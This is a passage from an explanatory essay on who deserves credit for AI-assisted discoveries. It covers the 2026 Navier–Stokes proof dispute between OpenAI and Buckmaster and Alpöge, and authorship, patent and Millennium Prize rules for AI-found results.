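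The agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran on the literature chose their own problems, so they are candidates for F-2. Such cases may be more common than published grades suggest. Tian and Narayanan wonder whether authors would be willing to disclose that an AI system had thought of the question. If they don't, readers have almost no way to find out, because a question is usually a sentence or two that anyone could have written, while a proof may show traces of how it was found.

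## Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Charles Fefferman of Princeton had written out the question for the institute in 2000; OpenAI's agents did not choose it. Two mathematicians in Madrid had developed the approach. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year extending it with AI systems, including OpenAI's. People still disagree about whether, and how, any of that unpublished work reached OpenAI.

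### The problem with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity at each point and p is its pressure, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up the push of the pressure, the friction inside the fluid (ν is its viscosity) and any outside force f, such as gravity or a propeller. A second equation is the condition that the fluid does not compress. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

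Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can blow up, meaning reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would be a failure of the equations. "Smoothly" means that the fluid's velocity has derivatives of every order, with no jumps or infinities.

Fefferman listed four statements, and a proof of any one of them would settle the prize problem. According to A and B, a smooth start always leads to smooth motion if there is no outside force. According to C and D, some smooth start and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. A and C are about unbounded space, and B and D are about a fluid whose pattern repeats in every direction. In unbounded space, a breakdown that needs a force therefore proves C but leaves A open. A breakdown without a force would disprove A, and it would also prove C because a force of zero is smooth.

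Most experts leave the force out of the problem because they assumed it would make no difference. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* predicted that some of them would call a solution that includes a force a loophole.

### The idea from Madrid

For years, most people looking for a blowup simulated one on a computer and then proved that the errors in the simulation were too small to matter. Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers in his 2021 doctoral thesis under Diego Córdoba. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, by 2023 the two had proved that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a badly behaved force.

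Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, gives the outline of their method. Write the equation as N(u) = f, where N(u) is the force it takes to make the fluid move as u describes. Start with a gentle flow u₁ and its force f₁. Then add a much finer ripple u₂, so that

N(u₁ + u₂) = f₁ + f₂.

The aim is to create a large ripple with only a tiny extra outside force f₂, which is possible if the existing flow amplifies the ripple. The ripple then amplifies a still finer one, and so on. With infinitely many ripples packed into a finite time, the speed can grow without limit.

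It is hard to keep the total force smooth. Suppose the extra forces are sin(kx)/k² for k = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The forces and their slopes shrink quickly, but every second derivative has size 1, so the second derivatives don't add up to anything definite and the total isn't smooth, even though each force is. To avoid this, the forces must shrink faster than any power of 1/k. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa managed this for a simpler equation, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material, but not for Euler or Navier–Stokes.

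Fefferman calls the two of them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it would have been nice to finish the job themselves.

### A year with Claude and Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge took up the Madrid program as a personal project, independently of their employers. They used Claude and Codex, running Codex mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. They made slow progress for most of the year. On August 15 they obtained blowups with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids that move because of differences in density. A language model had written the first proof that Alpöge sent, which Buckmaster called the most horrendous he had ever read. By August 22 they had verified the Euler proof in Lean, and they began rewriting it so that people could follow it.

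Tao (2026) called the result "a remarkable achievement" and wrote that they had found a variant of the Madrid method that covered the two further equations and would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes. Tao wrote this a few hours before OpenAI's announcement.

They also believed they had a blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but held the result back because the Lean check had not finished. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, a newsletter on AI and science, reports Lance Fortnow's observation that a Lean proof now works as a time stamp in priority disputes.

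Buckmaster gives generous credit to the Madrid ideas but does not say what he, Alpöge and the models each contributed. The variant that made the force smooth could have come from a person or a model, and only the session records could show which. Choosing the research program was a substantial human contribution, though, since Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else working on it.

### OpenAI's run

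According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training an unusually capable new model since August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumor that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They launched agents that day, and on September 5, about 88 hours after the first ones started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof of statements C and D. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

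OpenAI's account discloses these decisions by people:

1. They aimed the effort at every open Millennium problem and a few others.
2. They used a model that was still in training.
3. They sorted the agents into groups of different sizes, let members of a group communicate, and gave them tools for running code and reading a stored copy of the internet.
4. They gave statements A and B to some groups, and C and D to others.
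5. They added some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can blow up without a force.
6. After nearly 100 agents solved that Euler problem in about 50 hours, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems.
7. They put the Euler solution into those agents' prompts.
8. They switched to a further trained version of the model partway through.
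9. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches.
10. They used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and passed these on in new prompts. The group that found the proof received such guidance.
11. They had GPT-6 Astra write and verify a Lean version, which took another 17 hours.

None of the items on this list is a mathematical step supplied by a person, but some of the decisions greatly narrowed the search. A group given statement C had to look for a blowup and was allowed to use a force. Other groups received A and B, so OpenAI's researchers did not have to guess which answer was right, but they had to pay for both searches. Pooling the insights also required judging which ones were useful. Codex seems to have done much of that judging, and OpenAI says that the new prompts drew on the agents' own results.

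The paper names only OpenAI as its author, but the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

### How a rumor can contribute

A rumor can contribute to a discovery even if it contains no mathematics. Suppose a company thinks its model has a 3% chance of solving a famous problem, and each attempt costs $5 million. The expected cost per success is about $167 million, so the company might not try. If it hears that someone with a similar model has just succeeded, it might raise its estimate to 50%, which lowers the expected cost to $10 million. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes its decision similarly, citing the rumor and its model's new performance as the two reasons it launched the attempt. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*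 (Mills, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compares this to computer security in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. He cites Anil Madhavapeddy's point that the rumor of a bug is now enough for someone to find it, because they can set agents to look. Similarly, AlphaEvolve found much better Nikodym sets after its users told it how large a saving was possible.

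How much a rumor helps depends on its content. It might reveal only that someone has solved a famous problem, or also which problem, whether the answer was a blowup, and whether the method used a smooth force. OpenAI admits only to having heard the vaguest version. The rumor was also wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved any Millennium problem.

If OpenAI's account is right, Buckmaster and Alpöge helped cause the run but contributed no idea to it. Under a strict counterfactual test, they might deserve a large share of the credit, but most people would not give credit for unknowingly prompting a competitor to start. But if the rumor included the method, they contributed the knowledge that a little-used approach was working, which could save months of searching.

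The public record also does not show whether the Euler result was OpenAI's only reason for moving its agents to Navier–Stokes. That result was a good enough reason, but on September 3 Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to say that the rumor was probably about him and that the project was personal. He did not name the problem, but he is a specialist in fluid equations, so his name alone suggested Navier–Stokes. If the Euler agents started with the others, their 50 hours ended on September 3 or early on September 4, which means OpenAI received the email at nearly the same time as it moved its agents.

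### Buckmaster's account and OpenAI's replies

Late on September 7, Buckmaster released the papers with a statement about two calls he had with Bubeck and another OpenAI employee the day before. OpenAI announced its own result about twelve hours later.

The two sides' accounts of human input are now fairly close. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first told Alpöge there had been very little, and told him that the model had only received the problem statement. He says it emerged during the calls that a whole team had tried several things, that the team had started with the unforced problem, and that Codex had written the prompt he saw. OpenAI described a similar effort in its post the next day, but did not say when the groups working on C and D began. If people added those groups after learning more about the rumor, Buckmaster's suspicion becomes much stronger.

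Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's result used a force, and he wrote that a model would not arrive at that route in a few days from the problem statement. But the statement mentions a force in options C and D, so it gives more of a hint than he allowed. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and the Madrid papers were public. The agents could have found the method in those papers without learning anything about Buckmaster.

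The common source also makes similarities between the proofs hard to interpret, because two proofs that build on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa will look alike whether or not one team saw the other's work. Altman said that the approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck described the two Euler proofs as totally different, while OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. But OpenAI's Euler proof, like the Madrid work, amplifies a localized oscillation and repeats the construction at other scales, so it may also draw on that work. Better evidence that one team saw the other's work would be a feature that both proofs share and the Madrid papers lack, such as the particular device that made the force smooth.

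Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers. The pair could publish their Euler result a day before OpenAI published Navier–Stokes, or Buckmaster alone could write the paper on OpenAI's proof and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He says Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out because Alpöge works for Anthropic. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, he says, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

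Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". But Altman has given a similar account of the authorship offer, saying OpenAI found it difficult to offer the same terms to an Anthropic employee. OpenAI says it approached the pair to recognize their priority because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes.

The offer of sole authorship makes little sense as a way of assigning credit. If neither man's work influenced OpenAI's proof, Buckmaster had no better claim to write it up than any other expert. If their work did influence it, Alpöge's claim was as good as his. Alpöge's employer is irrelevant in both cases.

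### Did private prompts reach the model?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but that he got no answer about training.

An agent or employee could open a stored session during the run, or the company could train a model on old sessions. In the second case, the model could learn an idea and later produce it with no sign of where it came from. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. On training, the company first wrote that "de-identified data derived from their usage" was unlikely to have improved its models, but that it could not rule this out.

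*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an unsigned letter by a Belgian researcher, points out that a de-identified conversation can still contain a strategy, a construction or a list of the main obstacles. It says that using confidential drafts would be a serious breach, that hearing indirectly that a strategy is promising raises a question of fairness, and that independent discovery is legitimate. It concludes that the public evidence is not enough to tell which of these happened.

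OpenAI gave The New York Times a much firmer statement a day after its first. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the company called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system, including through training.

The two statements are compatible because the later one is narrower. It covers only the period since early July, which includes the August breakthrough, but the collaboration had lasted about a year. It also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, while he wrote of "our sessions". If both are true, the remaining possibility is that earlier sessions entered the training data. Those sessions took place during the slow period, when the pair were working through the literature and improving preliminary results. A model could have learned from them that the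 Madrid program was worth pursuing, but probably not how to get a smooth force for Euler.

Mills reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out of training. Live Science could not find out which kind of account Buckmaster had.

Torres also reports an allegation from Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, who believe that a proof by GPT-6 Astra drew on their ChatGPT discussions of a conjecture about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Torres's suggestion of a pattern is premature because neither pair can see OpenAI's training data, and mathematicians now discuss so many open problems with chatbots that some overlap is bound to occur by chance.

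### What evidence would settle it?

Both sides agree that a rumor preceded OpenAI's run, that Buckmaster and Alpöge have priority for the Euler result with a force, and that OpenAI's agents produced the September proof of Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster took a milder position than some headlines did, writing that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was "not accusing anyone of anything". The table lists the points still open.

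| Open point | Buckmaster | OpenAI | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rumor reveal the method? | Found the use of a force suspicious | Heard that two Millennium problems had fallen | Staff messages about the rumor, and the time of the first prompts for C and D |
| Why did the agents move to Navier–Stokes? | Thinks news of his work had arrived by then | The Euler result made it the most promising | Dated records of the decision and of who had read his email |
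| How much did people steer the agents? | A whole team, after first hearing "very little" | Describes the decisions listed above | All prompts, including the pooled insights and any edits to them |
| Are the proofs alike in more than their common source? | Disputes that they are different | They "differ significantly" | A comparison by specialists of both with the Madrid papers |
| Did private sessions enter the training data? | Got no answer | Impossible for his prompts of the last two months, not ruled out before that | The account settings and an outside search of the training data for the drafts |
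| What did Bubeck say on the calls? | Quotes threats | Bubeck calls the allegations false | Notes, text messages and the account of the third person on the calls |

Specialists can compare the proofs using the papers alone. Almost every other question depends on records that OpenAI holds. The company offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see all its prompts, which would help show how much people directed the model but not what it had learned in training. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. An investigator with access to the messages and training data could answer most of these questions without publishing either.

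A search that found no trace of the drafts in the training data would be strong evidence against that route. If the search did find them, their effect would still be uncertain. Measuring it would require retraining the model without the drafts and repeating the run many times, at millions of dollars per run. No record can show whether OpenAI would have attempted the problem that month without the rumor.

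### The Fields medallists' declaration

On September 3, two days before OpenAI's agents found their proof, Tao used Navier–Stokes as an example of how an AI solution could harm mathematics. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarizes his scenario. A company runs the whole search in private with enormous computing power and solves the problem, but adds almost nothing to the subject. Afterwards, Tao warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions now that a rumor alone can set off such an effort.

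On September 11, twenty-five Fields Medal winners issued a declaration, which *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces in full. They argue that AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value them because solving one has usually brought new understanding. They also object that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They do not name OpenAI or mention Navier–Stokes, but *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett) connects the declaration to the events of that week.

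More than 7,000 people had signed by September 18. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who expects the objections to look weaker over time. Nguyen argues that mathematicians have adapted to computer-assisted proofs and to proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and that groups of people can learn to interpret an AI system's proof too. This is a fair answer to the worry about understanding, but it does not address attribution, because a community can spend years studying a proof and still not know whose ideas went into it.

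The complaint about haste applies to both sides. Buckmaster described the Euler write-up as "AI slop" and apologized for it, explaining that the pair had released it early because of OpenAI. Despite the rush, he credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa prominently.

### Blowup without a force

On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof of the same result for the Euler equations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reports that they used AI heavily for both proofs and that both have Lean versions. Tao describes the Euler proof as readable, while the Navier–Stokes paper still needs work before it is a properly written proof.

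The Navier–Stokes result removes the loophole. It shows that statement A is false, which is the question most experts had in mind. "Who solved it?" therefore has different answers for different versions:

| Result | Who has priority | When |
|---|---|---|
| Euler blows up under a rough force | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | By 2023 |
| Euler blows up under a smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with Claude and Codex | August 2026 |
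| Euler blows up with no force | OpenAI's agents | Early September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes blows up under a smooth force | OpenAI's agents | September 5, 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes blows up with no force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI systems | November 2026 |

OpenAI has priority for the prize problem as Fefferman wrote it, and Alpöge and Buckmaster have priority for the version without a force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a strong claim to the main idea behind the September proof.

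Their claim to the November proof of Navier–Stokes is weaker, because that proof took a different route. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Buckmaster had been working in this area before the dispute. theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon the abstract of a talk Buckmaster gave in July about similar blowups, using calculations with guaranteed error bounds. The abstract does not mention outside forces, so it is an unlikely source for any leak of the forcing method. It is also good evidence that Buckmaster did not need OpenAI's September proof to think of the November approach.

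Credit for the Euler proof is harder to assign. Buckmaster had written on September 7 that the pair's withheld result suggested a path to a blowup without a force, so they probably had a plan. But by November they also knew from OpenAI's announcement that such a blowup existed, which is more specific than anything OpenAI says it learned from the rumor.

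## Who can be named as author, inventor or prizewinner?

OpenAI was able to list itself as the sole author of its Navier–Stokes proof because it published the paper itself. Journals, patent offices and prize committees have their own rules about whom they will name, and nearly all require a person. These rules can give strange results when an AI system supplies the main idea.

### What publishers require of an author

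The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many leading computer science journals, has three conditions for authorship, quoted in full in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. An author must be an identifiable human being, must have made a substantial intellectual contribution to some part of the work and helped write or revise the paper, and must take full responsibility for everything in the paper. ACM accepts pen names if it has the author's contact details, but it does not accept anonymous authors or a collective name such as "OpenAI".

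The ICMJE, whose guidance many medical journals follow, requires authors to contribute substantially to the research, help draft the paper or revise it critically, approve the final version, and agree to answer for its accuracy and integrity. It also rules out chatbots as authors. Authors must tell the journal how they used AI and describe this in the paper, in the acknowledgments if AI helped with the writing and in the methods section if it helped with the analysis.

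The website arXiv, where most mathematicians and physicists post papers before publication, has since 2023 required authors to report any significant use of AI that generates text and forbidden them to list it as an author. Each author takes full responsibility for the paper's contents, whatever tool produced them.

A proof that comes entirely from a model fits these rules badly. The model fails ACM's first and third conditions, and the people who ran it may fail the second. Employees who prepared the manuscript might pass, since contributing to one part of the work is enough. But then nobody named on the paper would have helped find the proof.

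### The Leiden Declaration and OpenAI's statement

Two documents from the summer of 2026 take opposite views of such a case. One is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a September 2025 conference in the Netherlands attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on the text. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

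According to the declaration, credit and responsibility belong to people and "should not be given to automated systems". Only human authors are responsible for making sure an argument is correct and cites earlier work completely and accurately. They should disclose the tools they used, and if they can't trace where an idea came from, they should say so in the paper.

In August, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, including new bounds on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI "would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of genuine human intellectual work". The company's employees prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and accepted responsibility for the proofs being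 correct.

Both sides therefore agree that people must take responsibility for a proof, but they disagree about whether those people should also get the credit when a machine found the proof.

### Accountability and honesty

The main argument for human authorship is that somebody has to be accountable. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, points out that an AI system can't sign a copyright agreement, testify in a misconduct investigation, suffer professional sanctions for fabricating data or respond to criticism after publication. The last point is weak, because a model can now write a competent reply to a critic. The point about sanctions is stronger. A reader commenting on the Silicon Reckoner post argues that holding software accountable is meaningless because punishing it makes no difference.

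These arguments exclude the model but not the company behind it. OpenAI can sign contracts, answer critics and be sued. The same reader would let a company take credit for its software's good results if it also accepted liability for the bad ones. ACM's requirement of a named human has a different justification. If thousands of employees share responsibility for a proof, it's possible that none of them has read it carefully.

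Some of the objections are legal and others are ethical. A commenter on Computational Complexity (2026), Lance Fortnow's blog, complains that academics rarely make clear which kind they mean. The difference matters because a legislature could give software the power to sign a copyright agreement, but that wouldn't make the software answerable for a false theorem.

OpenAI's argument is about honesty. Readers usually assume that the people who sign a proof found it, so signing a machine's proof gives a false impression. This is a good reason to say that a machine found the proof, but a weaker reason to leave people off the author line, because a note can correct the impression. The final version of the paper on the zeta function's zeros has a note crediting Claude with the discovery, and lists two human authors who answer for the result.

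The Leiden position is stricter than the accountability argument can justify, because it denies AI systems credit as well as authorship. Its reason is that AI "may obscure, but does not replace" the collective human labor behind a result. This is true of the people whose mathematics a model learned from. But they can't take responsibility for a new paper they have never seen, so they can't be its authors. Their labor is a reason to cite them, but it doesn't justify naming whoever ran the model as the author.

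OpenAI's own papers showed how easily a company can neglect that labor. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Another of the ten proofs shows that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way. Its key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Yet OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, a claim it later corrected.

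Miller calls this research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas properly in the paper, and blames the company's publicity. OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. But the complaint was about attribution, and nobody had claimed the proofs were wrong. The Leiden Declaration makes authors responsible for both attribution and correctness, whereas in August OpenAI had accepted responsibility only for correctness. An honest account of who made a discovery has to credit earlier researchers as well as the machine.

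### Michael Harris's criticism

Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician and member of the Leiden working group who writes Silicon Reckoner, accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by professing "deep respect" for the declaration's signers and rejecting their view of authorship in the next sentence. An AI-text detector classified the first sentence as human-written and the second as AI-generated, though Harris has no opinion on its reliability. Another of the declaration's authors told Harris that it was "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI to take all the responsibility and none of the credit.

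The charge of contradiction is weak because, as a reader replied, one can respect people and disagree with them. Who wrote the sentence also doesn't affect whether it is right. Harris's stronger point is that OpenAI will have to name human authors if it wants to publish in an ACM journal, which is relevant because several of the ten results are in theoretical computer science. But the existence of this rule doesn't show that it is a good one.

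In Silicon Reckoner, Harris also concedes that the Leiden position is a political statement and doesn't follow from a universal concept of what an author is. On this view, mathematicians are deciding how to run their profession, and they could reasonably reserve authorship for people to protect students' careers or to limit the influence of technology companies. This is a better defense than the claim that a machine can't really contribute. But it supports only a rule about whose name goes on the paper, because a profession can't decide who found a proof.

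### Could an AI system be a co-author without responsibility?

Another reader of Harris's post suggests a compromise in which ACM would let human authors list an AI system as a co-author that takes no responsibility for the paper. ACM already requires every human author to take responsibility for the whole paper, so people would still be accountable for all of it, and the author list would show that the AI had helped.

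Listing an AI as a co-author would be more honest than leaving it out, but an author list doesn't show what each author did. "Smith and Claude" could describe a mathematician who used Claude to tidy a proof or somebody who typed one prompt. Readers may also assume that the AI approved the final version, as human co-authors must under the ICMJE's rules. Each citation would also advertise a commercial product, which would give its maker a reason to encourage people to list it for minor help. A sentence describing what the AI did gives readers more information and avoids these problems.

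### Reporting roles instead of shares

CRediT, the list of contributor roles, offers a standard way to write such a description. It divides research into 14 roles, such as conceptualization, software, formal analysis and supervision (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026, *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*). Journals use it for people, but the same roles can describe a machine's work. The example below applies some of them to Robin, the FutureHouse system that proposed an eye-disease drug, and adds a column for the AI.

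| CRediT role | People | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Chose the disease | Proposed a way to treat it and candidate drugs |
| Methodology | Put the proposals into practice in the laboratory | Proposed the experiments |
| Software | Built Robin | None |
| Investigation | Ran the experiments | None |
| Formal analysis | None reported | Analyzed the data |
| Supervision | Oversaw the project | None |

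The table gives no percentages, but it shows that people chose the goal and did the physical work while Robin supplied most of the ideas in between. CRediT works less well for mathematics because a routine calculation and the central insight of a proof could both come under "formal analysis". Authors would need to add a sentence to identify which lemma or construction came from the AI.

Listing only people can also hide a change in who does the work. Bianchini and Coroama studied the CRediT statements of 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers published between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the number of people sharing each task fell below its earlier trend, especially for conceptualization, carrying out the research and writing. The drop was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together. The timing doesn't prove that AI replaced people in these tasks. But if a model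 took over a colleague's half of a task, a human-only record would show the remaining researcher doing all of it.

GAIDeT, which Yana Suchikova and colleagues published in 2025, is designed for generative AI. Authors choose from a list of research tasks, name the tool they used for each, and declare that they remain responsible for the paper. For Robin, they would list hypothesis generation, experimental design and data analysis. GAIDeT calls these tasks "delegated", which suits a researcher who asks a chatbot to summarize papers but is awkward when the AI proposes an idea that nobody had before.

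Caparelli Piochi would have authors disclose more when the AI contributed more. Authors would cite a simple tool in the methods section and thank an AI assistant in the acknowledgments. If the AI generated hypotheses or designed experiments, they would have to add a separate statement identifying the system and describing its role, its known limitations and how people validated its work. Named people would then take responsibility for specific parts of the research.

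For results that nobody can fully explain, Caparelli Piochi's proposal would hold authors responsible for how they tested the AI's answer, for admitting the limits of those tests and for deciding to publish, but not for the model's internal reasoning. This works well for an experiment that other laboratories can repeat. In mathematics, it would let authors publish a proof they don't understand as long as the proof checker Lean accepts it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* suggests that mathematical organizations might also require a human description of the central arguments.

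### Patents and the person who had the idea

Patent law is stricter about the source of an idea. In the United States, an inventor is someone who conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their mind. A general goal or research plan is not enough. Someone who only builds or tests another person's idea is not an inventor.

AZT was the first approved drug for HIV. Scientists at the company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of using it against the virus and sent it to the National Institutes of Health, where government scientists found in tests that it worked. In 1994 an appeals court ruled that the government scientists were not co-inventors on five of the six patents in dispute, because the company's scientists had the complete idea before the tests.

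From 2018, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed patent applications around the world for a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor and insisted that it had conceived both. A US appeals court rejected the applications in 2022 because an inventor must be a human being, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent, though its patent office doesn't examine whether an application meets all the legal requirements.

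In 2024, Germany's highest civil court ruled that the inventor must be human but let Thaler be named, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. This resembles the arrangement in the paper on the zeta zeros.

These cases leave open how much a person must contribute when an AI system helps. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office applied the test courts use for human co-inventors, which requires a person to have contributed significantly to the conception of the invention. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and asks only whether a human conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. It applies the co-inventor test only when two or more people are involved.

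The new test, which treats AI as a tool, could be harder for its users to pass. Two people who each supply half of an idea can be joint inventors. If an AI system supplies one of the halves, it can't be a joint inventor, and the person may not have conceived the complete invention alone. Examiners presume that the inventors named on an application are correct, so the question is more likely to come up later in court.

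Suppose FutureHouse wanted to patent the use of Robin's drug for the eye disease. By the reasoning in the AZT case, the people who tested the drug are not inventors, and neither are those who chose the disease, because they had only a goal. FutureHouse could argue that its researchers contributed more, but if they didn't, the idea legally has no inventor.

An invention that no human conceived can't receive a valid US patent. Its discoverers can keep it secret, but once they publish it, competitors can use it too. That may not matter much for an idea that took an afternoon of computing, but it could stop the development of a drug, because a company has little reason to pay for clinical trials if its rivals can sell the same treatment. Patent law therefore gives the strongest financial reason to credit a person. It doesn't directly affect the mathematical cases, since nobody can patent a theorem.

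### Prizes and the 2026 proofs

Prize committees usually reward people for an achievement, not for accepting responsibility for it. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a refereed publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute then decides whether to appoint a committee to examine it. The rules don't mention AI, but the million dollars can go to "one person" or to several solvers "or their heirs", which suggests that the institute had human winners in mind.

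The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The institute accepts no submissions and decides for itself which published solutions to consider, so nobody can claim the prize in the usual sense. OpenAI's choice of author could matter more. If a journal refuses to publish the proof without a named person, the proof may never meet the institute's publication requirements, although the institute can relax them if experts think a solution is likely to be correct. Even if a suitable journal had published the proof on September 8, 2026, the institute could not have awarded a prize before September 2028.

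The institute must also consider whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it. If so, the institute may mention the earlier work in the citation or give its author part of the award. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose published method preceded OpenAI's proof, are obvious candidates. This rule is unusually fair to earlier researchers, but it covers only their published work, not the unpublished drafts and rumors at the center of the Navier–Stokes dispute.

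If the institute can't decide who deserves the credit, it can choose not to award the prize. It can reconsider if new information emerges, but only after two more years. The institute may investigate for itself, but it won't consider extra material from a solution's author, so OpenAI couldn't send in logs to support its account. It gives no reasons to the people it evaluates and normally keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years, so other committees will learn little from its decision on Navier–Stokes about how to handle the next case.

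The Clay Mathematics Institute said in September that the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's rules would determine the credit (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026). It had to respond again after November 20, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), Alpöge had worked with Claude and posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean.

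The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) acknowledges that the prize rules date from when computers and formal verification were much less developed. But the institute is keeping the rules' principles, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It expects the path from Alpöge's announcement to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. A Lean proof can therefore prove the theorem without being enough to win the prize.

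If the prize depends on people understanding the proof, those who explain it afterwards do work that the prize requires, yet the rules provide only for solvers and people who published earlier work. A similar problem arose with the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent years filling in the details. The institute offered the whole prize to Perelman in 2010, but he turned it down, saying that Richard Hamilton, who had developed the method he used, had contributed no less than he had.

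Caparelli Piochi suggests honoring people for an AI discovery that would deserve a Nobel Prize, much as physicists receive prizes for building a detector. The 2024 chemistry prize fits this comparison well. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of it for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. However, they won for the tool itself, not for anything other scientists discovered with it. If an AI system found a cure after one prompt, the detector comparison wouldn't help a committee choose between the system's builders, the person who typed the prompt and the scientists who tested the cure.

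### How people assign credit in experiments

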